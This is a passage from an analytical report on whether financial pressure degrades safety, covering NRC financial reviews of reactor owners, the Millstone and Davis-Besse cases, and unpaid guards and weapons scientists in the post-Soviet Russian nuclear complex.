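The long delay between permit and operation is a more basic problem. The financial data for the Dresden 2 reactor in Illinois date from 1966, when its owner, Commonwealth Edison, earned more than seven times its interest bill. The safety grades begin 13 years later. Across the industry, average interest coverage fell from 3.6 in 1966 to 2.3 in 1980, and individual utilities moved up and down the rankings. Hendrickson and colleagues concluded that a utility's debt ratios and return on equity in the permit year did not reliably predict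 even the same measures several years later. Permit-year finances are therefore a poor basis for testing how finances during operation affect safety.

Wisconsin Public Service's record suggests a link between low debt and safety only if its debt is measured in the 1980s. In that decade it had one of the lowest debt ratios in the study, and its Kewaunee plant was consistently among the safest in the country. But when the utility received its permit in 1968, its debt ratio was about average. Even in the 1980s, the link does not hold across utilities, because others with little debt had very mixed safety records.

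Seabrook would have been the most informative case, but the study covered only plants with operating licences, and Seabrook did not have one yet. The plant's estimated cost rose from less than $2 billion for two reactors to about $5 billion for one. Public Service Company of New Hampshire filed for bankruptcy in January 1988, the first investor-owned electric utility to do so since the 1930s. The NRC had judged the company financially qualified ten years earlier.

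### Maine Yankee and the comparison of owners

In October 1996 an NRC assessment of the Maine Yankee plant found weak testing, deteriorating equipment and a failure to identify and fix problems. The assessors named two closely related root causes. Economic pressure to produce cheap electricity had limited the money for repairs and improvements, and staff did not question problems that managers thought unimportant.

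The plant's ownership seemed to make this worse. Ten New England utilities owned the company that ran Maine Yankee. The company kept no profits and had a $5 million fund for unexpected work, and the owners had to pay for anything beyond that from their own operating budgets. This resembles financial constraint more than distress. The Commission asked its staff whether plants with similar arrangements had similar problems.

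*Performance Issues Related to Ownership Structure* (Callan, 1997) reports the results of the NRC staff's study. The staff sorted 108 reactors into five groups by ownership, compared their safety grades, and counted how often each reactor had appeared on the Watch List, the NRC's list of plants that needed closer attention.

| Who owned and ran the plant | Reactors | Average operations grade | Average maintenance grade | Watch List appearances per reactor |
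|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single-plant company owned by several utilities (Maine Yankee's group) | 3 | 1.20 | 1.57 | 0.3 |
| A company that ran the plant but did not own it | 15 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 0 |
| Several owners, one of which ran it | 37 | 1.67 | 1.80 | 1.1 |
| One investor-owned utility | 44 | 1.60 | 1.78 | 2.0 |
| A government body | 9 | 1.95 | 2.11 | 6.2 |

Maine Yankee's group had the best grades of the five. It did less well on other measures, such as failures of safety systems, but it had only three reactors, so those averages could easily have been due to chance. The staff saw no readily apparent link between this kind of ownership and performance.

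However, the grades may be unreliable. Maine Yankee's average for operations was a perfect 1.00 over six assessments, but the special assessment later found serious weaknesses there. If routine grades didn't reflect the effects of economic pressure at the one plant where a dedicated team looked for them, the same could be true at other plants. That also weakens the 1988 study, which used the same grading system.

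The government-owned plants are better evidence against a simple link between money and safety. As a group, they had the worst average grades. Four reactors belonging to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, accounted for 31 of the 47 appearances in the Watch List's most serious category, which was for plants that had shut down and needed the NRC's permission to restart. Yet the Authority had held the highest possible bond rating for many years, according to Hendrickson and colleagues. A regulator that chose plants for inspection by credit rating would have put these reactors near the bottom of its list.

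### Plants that sell at market prices

Several states were deregulating their electricity markets by the time of the Maine Yankee assessment, and the NRC expected cost pressure to grow. Callan (1998), in *Update of Issues Related to Nuclear Power Reactor Financial Qualifications*, told the commissioners that inspectors had already seen bad responses to competition at Maine Yankee, Millstone and other plants, including backlogs of temporary repairs, poorer results in operator training and testing, more violations and more bitter complaints from staff.

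But Callan did not expect every plant to suffer. Earlier staff work had found no strong correlation between a plant's spending and its safety, and many of the cheapest plants had excellent safety grades. The most expensive plants might simply close, which would end the risk of an operating accident. Callan was more worried about marginal plants, whose owners might cut spending to stay in business. Aretz and colleagues similarly found that industrial firms took the worst risks when they were moderately distressed.

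In 2012, a would-be developer and the industry's trade association complained to the NRC that its financial review left merchant applicants stuck. Lenders would not commit money until a project had a licence, and the NRC could not issue a licence until the applicant had identified its funding. In 2013, the staff prepared a paper for the commissioners with several options, including abolishing the review.

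The paper used the NRC's newer inspection system, which began in 2000, to compare merchant plants with utilities. The NRC's *Policy Options for Merchant (Non-Electric Utility) Plant Financial Qualifications* (2014), which records the commissioners' votes, reproduces the result. Nine utility plants and no merchant plants had fallen into a category for plants with several weaknesses in their safety performance. In 2016 the NRC also cited an academic paper, Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, as showing no indication that plants outside rate regulation operated less safely.

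These comparisons show that selling at market prices does not in itself make a plant dangerous, but not that financial distress is harmless, because a merchant plant can be very profitable when electricity is expensive. Thomas Fredrichs, one of the NRC's financial staff, made this objection in an e-mail included in the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process Record for NCP-2013-002*. He argued that both utilities and merchant plants had made good profits during the previous decade, so the inspection data showed only "what happens when finances were ample". He expected cheap natural gas to put nuclear operators under new pressure, and thought the old data could not predict how they would respond.

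Closures could also make merchant plants look safer. If Callan was right that expensive plants tend to close when they face competition, the plants under the most financial pressure would drop out of the comparison, much as failed airlines do.

Merchant plants also have different incentives from regulated utilities. A merchant plant earns nothing when it is shut down, while a regulated utility may recover part of the cost of a shutdown from its customers. The merchant plant's owner therefore has a strong reason to prevent breakdowns, which is good for safety, but also to put off shutting down for an inspection. A comparison of average performance combines these two effects, so it cannot measure either one separately.

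### The staff dissent and the 2016 proposal

Fredrichs and two colleagues, Anneliese Simmons and Michael Dusaniwskyj, formally objected to the 2013 paper. They argued that if financial qualification stopped being a condition of the licence, the NRC would find it harder to identify, monitor and deal with licensees under financial stress. They also thought that the rules were already flexible, and that if a merchant applicant could not meet them, the fault might lie in its business plan.

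In reply, NRC managers questioned how well a review before licensing could predict a company's later financial health, since years could pass before the company became insolvent. They also thought investors were unlikely to put several billion dollars into an unsound project. The first point is fair, and the history of Seabrook supports it, but it does not address the dissenters' main concern, which was whether the NRC would keep its authority to ask questions later. The second is weaker, because investors had also financed Seabrook.

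The dissenters claimed that the Atomic Energy Act required the NRC to examine applicants' finances. The managers disagreed, because the Act lets the Commission request whatever financial information it "may determine to be necessary".

The commissioners voted in April 2014, and none of those who addressed the evidence thought it was strong enough to justify abolishing the review. George Apostolakis said he knew of no comprehensive or in-depth study of the connection between finances and safety, and William Magwood called the existing evidence anecdotal. Magwood also distinguished failing to build a plant from running one badly, because an unfinished reactor might ruin its investors but could not have a nuclear accident.

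Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the Commission, could not identify an earlier period when nuclear plants had found it so hard to operate profitably. She wanted the staff to study whether long periods of financial difficulty led to safety problems, and to use the results to guide inspections. Kristine Svinicki opposed any continuing review of operating plants' finances because she trusted the inspection system to find safety problems directly.

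The Commission chose to loosen the review. Under the proposal the NRC set out in 2016, an applicant would only have to "appear" financially qualified, the standard the agency already used for nuclear fuel facilities. The applicant would submit a plan showing that it understood the size of the project and could raise the money. An applicant with half its funding or less could still receive a licence, provided it had the money before construction began. The NRC had already applied this approach in February 2016, when it exempted two planned merchant reactors at the South Texas Project from the existing rules and licensed them.

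The check is more useful when it happens closer to construction, because an applicant can hold a combined construction and operating licence for years before it starts to build. But the check would still happen before the plant started operating.

### Watching a company after it has a licence

The NRC does not systematically review the finances of companies that already hold licences. Its staff look for signs of distress in financial reports and the trade press. A 1987 rule requires licensees to notify the agency if they enter bankruptcy proceedings. The NRC examines finances again when a licence changes hands or when a regulated utility becomes a merchant operator. In the second case, the company must submit five years of cost estimates and funding sources at least 75 days before the change.

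In the 1980s the NRC also wrote to struggling utilities to ask how their finances might affect safety. It wrote to Public Service Company of New Hampshire in August 1987, five months before the company went bankrupt, and to Gulf States Utilities about its River Bend plant. By late 1987, state schemes that rewarded utilities for meeting performance targets covered about 45 reactors. The NRC feared that these schemes would encourage managers to improve their measured results at the expense of safety.

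In a 1983 decision about Maine Yankee, the NRC held that it would not take enforcement action against an operator in financial difficulty without evidence of problems that could affect public health and safety. The NRC can therefore use financial information to decide where to look, but inspectors still have to find a safety problem before it takes enforcement action. Inspectors based permanently at each plant are well placed to notice overdue repairs or overworked staff, whatever the cause, but by then the cuts have already been made.

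In 1998 Callan described a situation in which that could be too late. Suppose a company's only asset is one merchant reactor, and a fault shuts it down for many months. The company loses its income but must still pay for repairs and for keeping the plant safe. It has a fund for dismantling the reactor, but NRC rules restrict that money to decommissioning and limit how early the company can withdraw it. The company could therefore run out of money for safety, and the NRC might have to order the plant to close permanently.

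The year before, Callan had reported that another NRC office was developing financial indicators for use in overseeing reactors. In 2016 the NRC considered replacing the review before licensing with continuous monitoring of licensees' finances, but rejected the idea, partly because nobody had tried it. The proposal it chose would have deleted the provision its staff used to request financial information from existing licensees. Macfarlane had wanted to keep that provision.

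## Millstone and Davis-Besse: cost cutting and a postponed inspection

Investigators reconstructed some of the decisions managers made about which repairs to make and which to put off at Millstone in Connecticut and Davis-Besse in Ohio. The NRC's comparisons between groups of reactors could not show how managers made such decisions. The owners of both plants were solvent but wanted to hold down costs. Much of the evidence comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress. GAO was examining the NRC, so it described the regulator's conduct in more detail than the owners' finances.

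### Northeast Utilities' low-cost strategy

Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone, on Long Island Sound. In *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities*, MacAvoy and Rosenthal trace the company's troubles to the mid-1980s, when it adopted a strategy, then fashionable among management consultants, of competing on low costs. It kept to the strategy for about a decade, despite strong resistance from employees, regulators and the public, and achieved much of the saving it wanted. In *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety*, they describe ten years in which earnings, the share price and executive pay improved overall while failures at the plants became more severe.

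Millstone's managers were worried about future competition. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997), an independent auditor working for the state of Connecticut concluded that in the late 1980s they had chosen to run the plant close to the minimum the NRC would accept. They postponed maintenance and let the backlog of unresolved problems grow. In December 1996, a consultant reported that the company's bonus schemes put too much weight on cost and production and too little on safety. In one of its own reviews, the company had also named an overemphasis on cost containment as a primary cause of poor performance in 1990 and 1991.

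From 1989, the Millstone 2 reactor had about seven failures of key safety systems a year, compared with an industry average of about three. Most other plants improved over the same period.

In May 1993, workers found a leaking valve at Millstone 2. Over the next 74 days, they tried about 30 times to fix it without shutting down the reactor. The attempts damaged the valve so badly that the company had to shut the reactor down anyway. If the valve had burst, the reactor could have lost cooling water. The NRC's senior inspector at the site had recommended a shutdown, but regional managers overruled the inspector because they saw no legal basis for ordering one.

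The NRC fined the company $237,500, which was less than the cost of a one-day shutdown. The agency estimated that cost at between $249,000 and $310,000 for a plant's owner. A manager who expected to be fined would still have had a financial reason to try the repair first.

In February 1996 the company closed Millstone 2 to investigate a suspected design fault in a safety system. By June all three reactors were shut down, and none could restart without the NRC's approval. Repairs cost several hundred million dollars. At the NRC's daily rate, keeping three reactors idle for a year would add roughly $270 million to $340 million. The NRC later proposed a fine of $2.1 million, the largest in its history, according to Modern Power Systems' *NRC recommends 2 million fine for Northeast Utilities after safety violations*. That was about what one idle reactor cost in a week. The shutdown was a much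 larger penalty than the fine, but it came years after the company had made its savings.

### Employees who raised concerns

Many of Millstone's employees knew about the problems. *EA-96-439* (1996), an NRC order to the plant's operator, described a workplace that did not tolerate dissent. Company reviews since 1991 had repeatedly found that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns. Employees took an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC, which the agency saw as a sign that the company's own procedure for handling concerns did not work. Inspectors were finding so many defects in 1996 that the NRC concluded some staff had been reluctant to report what they knew. The NRC ordered the company to hire an independent organisation to oversee how the company handled safety concerns.

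Cost pressure could explain the hostility, since a justified concern may require expensive work. But the NRC did not make that connection in its order. It described managers who lacked skill at handling concerns and disliked admitting mistakes, and any company can have such managers. Whatever the motive, retaliation makes it harder for a regulator to learn about problems that its own inspectors have missed.

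The company's quality auditors also warned managers. An NRC team found in 1996 that the auditors were generally good at identifying weaknesses, but that managers were often slow to respond or did only part of what was needed.

### Was cost the cause?

The auditor's account supports a causal link between cost cutting and neglect. The backlog grew after the cuts, and before the plant closed, people inside the company had already blamed the emphasis on cost.

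Other evidence points to generally bad management. In July 1996 an internal team listed three fundamental causes of the decline, and cost was not among them: weak leadership at the top, low standards, and poor management and interpersonal skills. An industry veteran whom the company hired to repair Millstone also blamed leadership, and called the organisation nearly the most dysfunctional he had encountered. At least one fault at Millstone 2 dated from 1975, about ten years before the low-cost strategy began. The NRC reported similar failings at Haddam Neck, another of the company's plants, for which it had imposed fines of $650,000. This suggests the problem was not confined to Millstone, but that would be expected whether the cause was cost cutting or generally bad management.

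Weak leadership and cost cutting are also hard to separate, because the same executives set the budgets. The consultant who criticised the bonus schemes thought the company had mismanaged its nuclear plants for ten years, roughly as long as the low-cost strategy had lasted. The events of 1995 offer a partial test. After NRC officials met the company's trustees that March, the company replaced many senior managers and began paying for the repairs the NRC wanted, but the improvements the NRC was looking for did not follow. Money was therefore not enough to fix the plant quickly, though a backlog that had grown for years might have taken more than a year to clear under any managers.

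### The hole in Davis-Besse's reactor head

At Davis-Besse, a plant on Lake Erie that belonged to FirstEnergy, the pressure concerned the timing of one inspection. Pressurised water cools the plant's reactor, and it contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the reactor vessel's steel lid, or head, which is about six inches thick. If a nozzle cracks, water can leak onto the head, and under some conditions the acid rapidly corrodes the steel.

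In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. Cracks around a nozzle are more dangerous than cracks along its length, because the nozzle may snap off. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. A thorough inspection required shutting down the reactor.

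FirstEnergy proposed to wait until April 2002, after a refuelling shutdown it had already planned for 31 March. It told the NRC that the reactor met safety requirements and would continue to do so until then. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of December and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. Eight days later the official in charge of reactor regulation accepted a compromise that let Davis-Besse run until 16 February if the company took extra precautions, including assigning an additional operator to the control room.

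On 7 March 2002, during the shutdown, FirstEnergy found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor head. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), acid had eaten through the steel down to a stainless steel lining. The lining was less than a third of an inch thick and had bulged and begun to crack. If the lining had given way, cooling water would have escaped, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The plant stayed closed for two years.

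The delay caused little of the damage, because the corrosion had been going on for at least four years, but it lengthened the time the plant ran with a weakened head. The NRC later estimated, with many caveats, that the head would have lasted 2 to 13 months after 16 February. At the low end, it would have failed in mid-April, about two weeks after the shutdown date FirstEnergy had originally wanted.

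### What FirstEnergy knew and what it told the NRC

There had been plenty of signs of a leak. From 1998 to May 2001, workers had to clean boric acid from the building's air coolers 28 times, although these had seldom needed cleaning before. Acid clogged the filters of the radiation monitors hundreds of times. After repairs in 1999, the reactor still lost between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons of water a minute from unidentified leaks, compared with 0.06 or less a few years earlier. This was well below the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute, so neither the company nor the NRC treated it as urgent.

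David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, accused FirstEnergy of failing to report earlier signs of corrosion. In Ideastream's *Davis Besse Documentary* (2002), he said that by 1998 the deposits on the head were too thick to see the metal underneath. Company records from the 2000 refuelling indicated that workers had cleaned the head, but they had not finished the job.

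However, the NRC already had much of the relevant information. Its resident inspectors knew about the leakage, the clogged filters and the rust. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of them a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the head. The inspector did not remember seeing it, but told GAO that he would not have thought it important. This makes deliberate concealment harder to establish, though it does not excuse inaccurate records. GAO did not judge the company's conduct, because the Justice Department and NRC investigators were still looking into what the company had known.

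FirstEnergy appears to have had a financial motive for postponing the inspection. During the 42-day refuelling shutdown in 2000, it spent $23 million on replacement electricity, or about $550,000 a day. At that rate, replacement power alone would have cost nearly $8 million for a separate two-week shutdown to inspect the nozzles. The company could avoid most of this cost by combining the inspection with refuelling.

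FirstEnergy also had a much larger financial reason to look after the head. The repairs, replacement electricity and other costs of the long shutdown came to about $640 million, while a routine refuelling shutdown cost about $60 million. Hendrickson and colleagues described this deterrent, but it works only if managers believe serious damage is likely. FirstEnergy's managers thought the head was safe, so a delay seemed to offer a certain saving with little risk of a loss.

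### The regulator's view of the owner's costs

The NRC's inspector general reported on the postponement in December 2002. He found that FirstEnergy's request and the staff's decision to grant it were "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact". The staff broke no rule by considering the company's costs, since one of the NRC's official goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on plant owners. But the inspector general thought the decision conflicted with the purpose of the August request, which was to get the most vulnerable plants inspected promptly.

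All five commissioners rejected this finding. In a rebuttal published by the NRC (2003), Chairman Richard Meserve wrote that the agency considers an owner's costs only after it is satisfied that a plant is safe. The relevant experts had unanimously agreed that cracked nozzles posed no significant safety problem before 16 February. The cracks FirstEnergy eventually found were of the size and type the staff had predicted. The staff had not known about the corrosion, and Meserve thought it unfair to judge their decision by what was discovered later. He added that the August request had always allowed owners to argue for a later date, and that the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy could not justify one.

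Meserve's argument holds only if the safety judgement was sound, and GAO gave reasons to doubt that it was. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to close a plant, so it borrowed guidance for approving changes to licences. Its estimate of the accident risk exceeded the level it normally accepted, and GAO's consultants thought even that estimate was too low. The NRC also took more than a year to publish its reasoning, and GAO could not tell from the documents whether the decision had been reasonable. It is therefore hard to verify either the commissioners' claim that safety came first or the inspector general's claim about how much weight cost carried. Cost certainly explains why FirstEnergy asked for the delay, since the main advantage of the later date was avoiding a separate shutdown.

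Companies can easily challenge deadlines of this kind. The NRC had chosen 31 December because it gave owners five months to plan, and its staff had no good answer when they had to explain why that date was safer than 1 January. Each extra day of operation adds only a little risk and spares the company the definite cost of a day's shutdown. A company can therefore ask for a short extension to save money, and a regulator that considers each request separately may find no point at which to refuse.

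The inspector general also thought the NRC had come to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, but the commissioners denied this. According to the inspector general, the official who accepted the compromise said he had never intended to issue the order because he lacked a legal basis for it. The commissioners replied that no senior colleague remembered him expressing such doubts. His reported explanation closely resembles the one regional managers gave for leaving Millstone 2 open in 1993. By 2004, the NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once in its history, in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania.

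### What the accounts could have told an outsider

Anyone looking for financial distress in Northeast Utilities' accounts would have missed the problem at Millstone, because the cuts that weakened the plant also helped to raise profits. Maintenance cuts may have had the same effect at some small Canadian airlines. Low spending is not a reliable warning sign either, since many of the plants that spent the least had excellent safety grades. The NRC's records were more useful, because an outsider who compared them with the accounts would have seen profits improving while safety systems failed at twice the industry average. That combination might be worth looking for at other companies, but the evidence for it comes from one company whose outcome is already known.

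Under the inspection system the NRC introduced in 2000, Davis-Besse received the best possible rating every time until FirstEnergy discovered the hole. The NRC's regional office was short of staff and inspected the plant less because of its good reputation, sending inspectors to plants that seemed to be in more trouble. FirstEnergy could pay for the two-year shutdown and restart the plant, so a test for approaching insolvency probably would not have flagged the company either.

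Many other owners were under financial pressure similar to Northeast Utilities'. In 1997 a private research group judged that as many as 37 nuclear sites might have to close because their electricity cost more to produce than it was expected to sell for. Fourteen reactors were on the NRC's Watch List at the time, and the consultants Arthur Andersen identified ten more with similar safety indicators. Even if each of these 24 reactors had been at a different one of the 37 sites, 13 of the sites would have had no reactor in either group.

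Poor safety also occurred without pressure from shareholders. GAO compared Millstone with Salem in New Jersey and Cooper in Nebraska, two other plants with a history of safety problems, and mainly blamed weak management at both. Cooper belonged to a public power district, yet it averaged about six safety system failures a year, almost as many as Millstone 2. The NRC found that the plant had manipulated air pressure in neighbouring buildings so that its control room would pass a test. An operator can therefore evade oversight without a profit motive, although a public body may have its own budget pressures.

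Davis-Besse is best compared with the other reactors that the NRC considered highly susceptible to cracking. Only one other owner asked for more time, proposing to shut down D.C. Cook's second reactor in mid-January. The NRC agreed because that reactor had already been idle for about a month that autumn. The rest planned to inspect by the deadline. FirstEnergy looks unusually reluctant by comparison, but some of those owners may have already scheduled an autumn shutdown, which would have made the inspection much cheaper for them. An outsider would need each reactor's refuelling schedule as well as its owner's accounts to tell whether those owners were more careful than FirstEnergy or had less to lose.

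## The former Soviet weapons complex: unpaid guards and scientists

Unlike the companies that owned Millstone and Davis-Besse, many Russian nuclear institutes in the 1990s could not pay their bills, although some held enough material for several bombs. The institutes belonged to the state, so they had no shareholders who might profit from a gamble. But like distressed firms, they had too little cash for wages, electricity and repairs.

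The Soviet Union built ten closed cities for nuclear weapons work. Outsiders could not enter them, public maps left them out, and residents had better pay and better-stocked shops than other Soviet citizens. According to *Proliferation Concerns in the Russian Closed Nuclear Weapons Complex Cities* (Flores, 2004), government funding became erratic or stopped after 1991, and employees went months without wages.

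The atomic energy ministry nevertheless kept most of its weapons workforce. Kramer estimates in *Demilitarizing Russian Weapons Scientists* that 150,000 to 160,000 people worked on nuclear explosives at the end of the Soviet period, and that the weapons institutes and factories still employed 125,000 to 130,000 in early 2001. In 1999 the ministry counted 30,000 to 50,000 surplus employees who would not find other work if dismissed. A private firm would probably have laid off many of them, but the ministry paid them late instead. As a result, many people with access to weapons material or knowledge stayed in their jobs with good reason to resent their employer.

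### Guards and alarms in 1998

The worst period followed Russia's financial crisis of August 1998. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, listed incidents from the second half of that year in a memo for the university's Belfer Center. In September the atomic energy minister told protesting workers that the government owed his ministry more than $170 million and had sent nothing for two months. Some 47,000 unpaid nuclear workers joined protests around the country, and their union put back wages across the sector at over $400 million.

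That month an American team visited the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow and saw an unguarded building that contained 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for several bombs. The building had no guard because the institute could not afford the salary of $200 a month. Elsewhere, guards left their posts to look for food, or were reluctant to patrol because they had no winter uniforms. Some sites had new security equipment but no money to maintain it. At others, unpaid bills led to power cuts that shut down the alarms, cameras and radiation detectors.

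The troops who guarded the warheads were also short of pay. Their commander, General Igor Volynkin, said in October that Russia could fully protect its nuclear weapons. But he acknowledged that his men had received their wages only up to July, and that his directorate was helping officers get potatoes and vegetables instead of cash.

The link between financial pressure and weak security is clearer here than at Millstone. Weak security at individual sites could not have caused a national financial crisis, which rules out reverse causation, and the connection between an unpaid electricity bill and an alarm without power is obvious without statistics. The timing also fits. Luongo and Bunn wrote in *A Nuclear Crisis In Russia* that the economic crisis threatened to undo six years of steady improvement in the security of the country's nuclear stockpile.

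Some incidents had other causes. Guards at several sites switched off alarms or cut the cables because they were tired of false alarms. At Mayak, which stored over 30 tons of plutonium, a sergeant shot three fellow guards and escaped with a rifle, and Bunn gives no motive. Bunn told PBS that Russia's security systems did not suit the threat they now faced, so the sites would have needed new equipment even if wages had arrived on time.

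Bunn was also looking for alarming incidents, and the Boston Globe published a shorter version of the memo as "Some Horror Stories Since July". The list leaves out every site where unpaid guards stayed at their posts.

### What weapons specialists said they would do

Scientists posed a different problem, because they could sell what they knew without stealing anything. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, commissioned the Russian sociologist Valentin Tikhonov to study the scientists' living conditions and plans. *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov, 2001) presents surveys from five nuclear cities and three missile enterprises. According to Kramer, the 1999 survey covered hundreds of specialists.

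More than 62% of employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month. Fifty-eight percent of the nuclear experts had taken second jobs, and 89% said their living conditions had declined since 1992. The missile enterprises were also struggling, but less severely. Twenty-eight percent of experts there had second jobs, and 67% reported worse economic conditions.

The surveys also asked about working abroad, and Kramer compared the answers with results from 1992.

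| | Nuclear specialists | Missile specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to work abroad, 1992 | 46% | 62% or 72% |
| Wanted to work abroad, 1999 | 9% or 14% | 25% |
| Of those, actively looking for a foreign job | one-third | one-fifth |
| Actively looking, as a share of all specialists | about 3% to 5% | about 5% |

Two cells contain two figures each because the published accounts disagree. Kramer gives 9% for nuclear specialists in 1999, but Carnegie's summary of Tikhonov's report gives 14%. Kramer gives both 62% and 72% for missile specialists in 1992. Whichever figures are right, interest in leaving fell by more than half in both groups during years when most specialists thought they were getting poorer.

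People who wanted to leave might already have gone by 1999, but that could explain only part of the fall. Kramer estimates that the nuclear weapons workforce shrank by 22% at most. If 22 of every 100 specialists had left, all of them from the 46 who had wanted to work abroad, 24 of the remaining 78 would still have wanted to go. That is 31%, more than double the highest figure for 1999. Either many people changed their minds or the two surveys reached different kinds of people.

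Of those who still wanted to leave, 85% gave economic reasons. Pay for nuclear weapons scientists rose sharply in 1999, which may have persuaded some to stay. But Kramer points out that emigration had already begun to fall in the mid-1990s, when funding shortages were especially severe. A forecast based on unpaid wages would have predicted a rise.

Most of the nuclear specialists who hoped to leave were thinking of Western Europe or North America. When asked which countries they would refuse to work in, 59% named Iraq, 42% Pakistan, 33% Libya and 24% Iran. Missile specialists were less selective. Only 11% ruled out Iran, and 21% told Tikhonov's researchers they would work in another country's military industry. One respondent explained that "the main thing is that I should be paid money".

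In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, countries that worried Western governments. According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a 2004 lecture by Ball, the atomic energy ministry had refused to let the researchers into its institutes. The sample therefore came from twenty institutes outside the nuclear weapons programme, though some of the work at those institutes could still be relevant to weapons.

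Scientists who had done weapons research were no more or less willing than the others. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a second paper based on the survey, found that younger scientists were less likely to believe they had a responsibility to society for their work. Differences in values, as well as in income, may therefore explain some of the variation in willingness.

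### Why so few of the willing went

A scientist can tell an interviewer that he would consider a job in Iran without committing himself to anything. He may have a civilian post in mind, and he does not have to find an employer, move his family or get past the security services. The wording of the question also matters a great deal, because "would consider" is a much weaker test than "want". In Tikhonov's survey, at most 14% of nuclear specialists wanted to work anywhere outside Russia, while about 20% of Ball and Gerber's scientists would consider four of the least attractive destinations, though the two groups also worked at different institutes.

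There is very little evidence that scientists acted on such answers. In their introduction to Tikhonov's report, Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal say they know of only one attempt by a large group to leave for a country of concern. In 1992 the authorities took missile experts from Miass off a plane at a Moscow airport before it left for North Korea. They found no concrete evidence of any other case, though they mention unconfirmed reports that three experts from a former Soviet country had joined the Taliban. Newspapers reported that Soviet weapons scientists were in ten countries, including Iraq, Libya and North Korea, but Kramer says no credible evidence ever confirmed this.

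In December 1998 The New York Times reported that Iranian officials were offering Russian scientists up to $5,000 a month to work on germ warfare. As late as 1996, some scientists had earned less than $50 a month. If the report was accurate, the financial temptation was very strong, yet Kramer found no hard evidence that any Russian scientist had gone to Iran to do such work.

One reason may be that they had safer ways to earn a living. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few weapons experts had sold secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. The Russian state also made leaving difficult. The Miass group seems to have been ready to go, but the authorities kept them in Russia. The small number of defections is weak evidence that unpaid scientists are loyal, because many of them never had a realistic chance to defect.

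Some scientists may also have sold their knowledge undetected. They could have sent information by fax or computer without leaving their desks. Parrish and Robinson (2000) argue that training foreigners at institutes in the former Soviet Union had become the greater risk. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. A National Academies Press report warns that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could do serious damage.

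The survey results are hard to use. Kramer estimates that 60,000 to 75,000 former Soviet specialists had the most dangerous expertise. If a fifth of the lower figure would consider working for a hostile state, that is 12,000 people. Even if 60 of them had secretly done so, the survey answer would have been a false alarm for the other 99.5%. But 60 secret transfers of weapons knowledge could be a disaster, so a government could reasonably worry about the whole group without having grounds to suspect any particular member.

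Thefts of nuclear material are better documented. Bunn told PBS that thieves had taken kilogram quantities from Russian facilities on several occasions. Viktor Yerastov, who was in charge of accounting for nuclear material at the atomic energy ministry, said the amount reportedly stolen in the Chelyabinsk region in 1998 was enough for a bomb. Security failed in these cases, but attributing the failures to low pay would require knowing who the thieves were and whether their employers owed them wages.

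### Paying people to stay

Western governments responded by paying the scientists. In 1992 the United States, Russia, Japan and a group of European countries founded the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which gave weapons experts grants for civilian research. The Arms Control Association notes that the US departments of Defense, Energy and State all ran programmes to create jobs for these experts. By 2008 the United States had spent more than $1.2 billion to discourage the spread of weapons expertise, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*. The money paid for short research contracts and more lasting jobs. The Energy Department had a separate programme to protect nuclear material.

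Kramer expected the job programmes to have little effect, however well governments designed them, because there were too many people to employ. But the programmes' $1.2 billion, spread evenly over 18 years and 60,000 to 75,000 specialists, comes to between $74 and $93 a month each, when most employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50. Much of the money would have gone on equipment and administration, though. The bigger difficulty was that research contracts end, and Russia's private sector had absorbed only a small proportion of the former weapons staff.

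Ball and Gerber provide the main evidence that the grants worked. Only 12% of scientists who had received a Western grant would consider working in the four countries, compared with 25% of those who had not. Each group contained about 300 people, so a gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The grants may not have caused this difference. A scientist good enough to win a Western grant probably has other job offers and friends in Western universities, and might have refused to work in Iran anyway. The International Science and Technology Center also paid for the survey to evaluate its own programmes, and its grantees may have been reluctant to tell researchers they would consider working for Iran. Comparing successful applicants with rejected ones would be fairer, because both groups wanted Western money. But rejected applicants made up only 12% of the sample, or about 72 people,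 and the 25% figure combines them with scientists who never applied.

Ball and Gerber's conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, adds that Russian grants did not reduce scientists' willingness to work in the four countries. If Western grants reduced it only by raising incomes, Russian grants should have reduced it too, though they may have been too small to matter. If they were large enough, the difference probably came from contact with Western colleagues, or from whatever had enabled some scientists to win Western grants.

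Flores thought that raising incomes could even be counterproductive, and recommended investing in local industry and infrastructure instead. She compared migration in 33 Russian regions, six of which contained the ten closed cities, and found that more people left regions with higher incomes. The result is plausible, since a family with savings can afford to move. But Flores had no migration figures for the closed cities themselves, and a pattern across the whole population of a region is poor evidence of how a weapons designer would respond to a pay rise.

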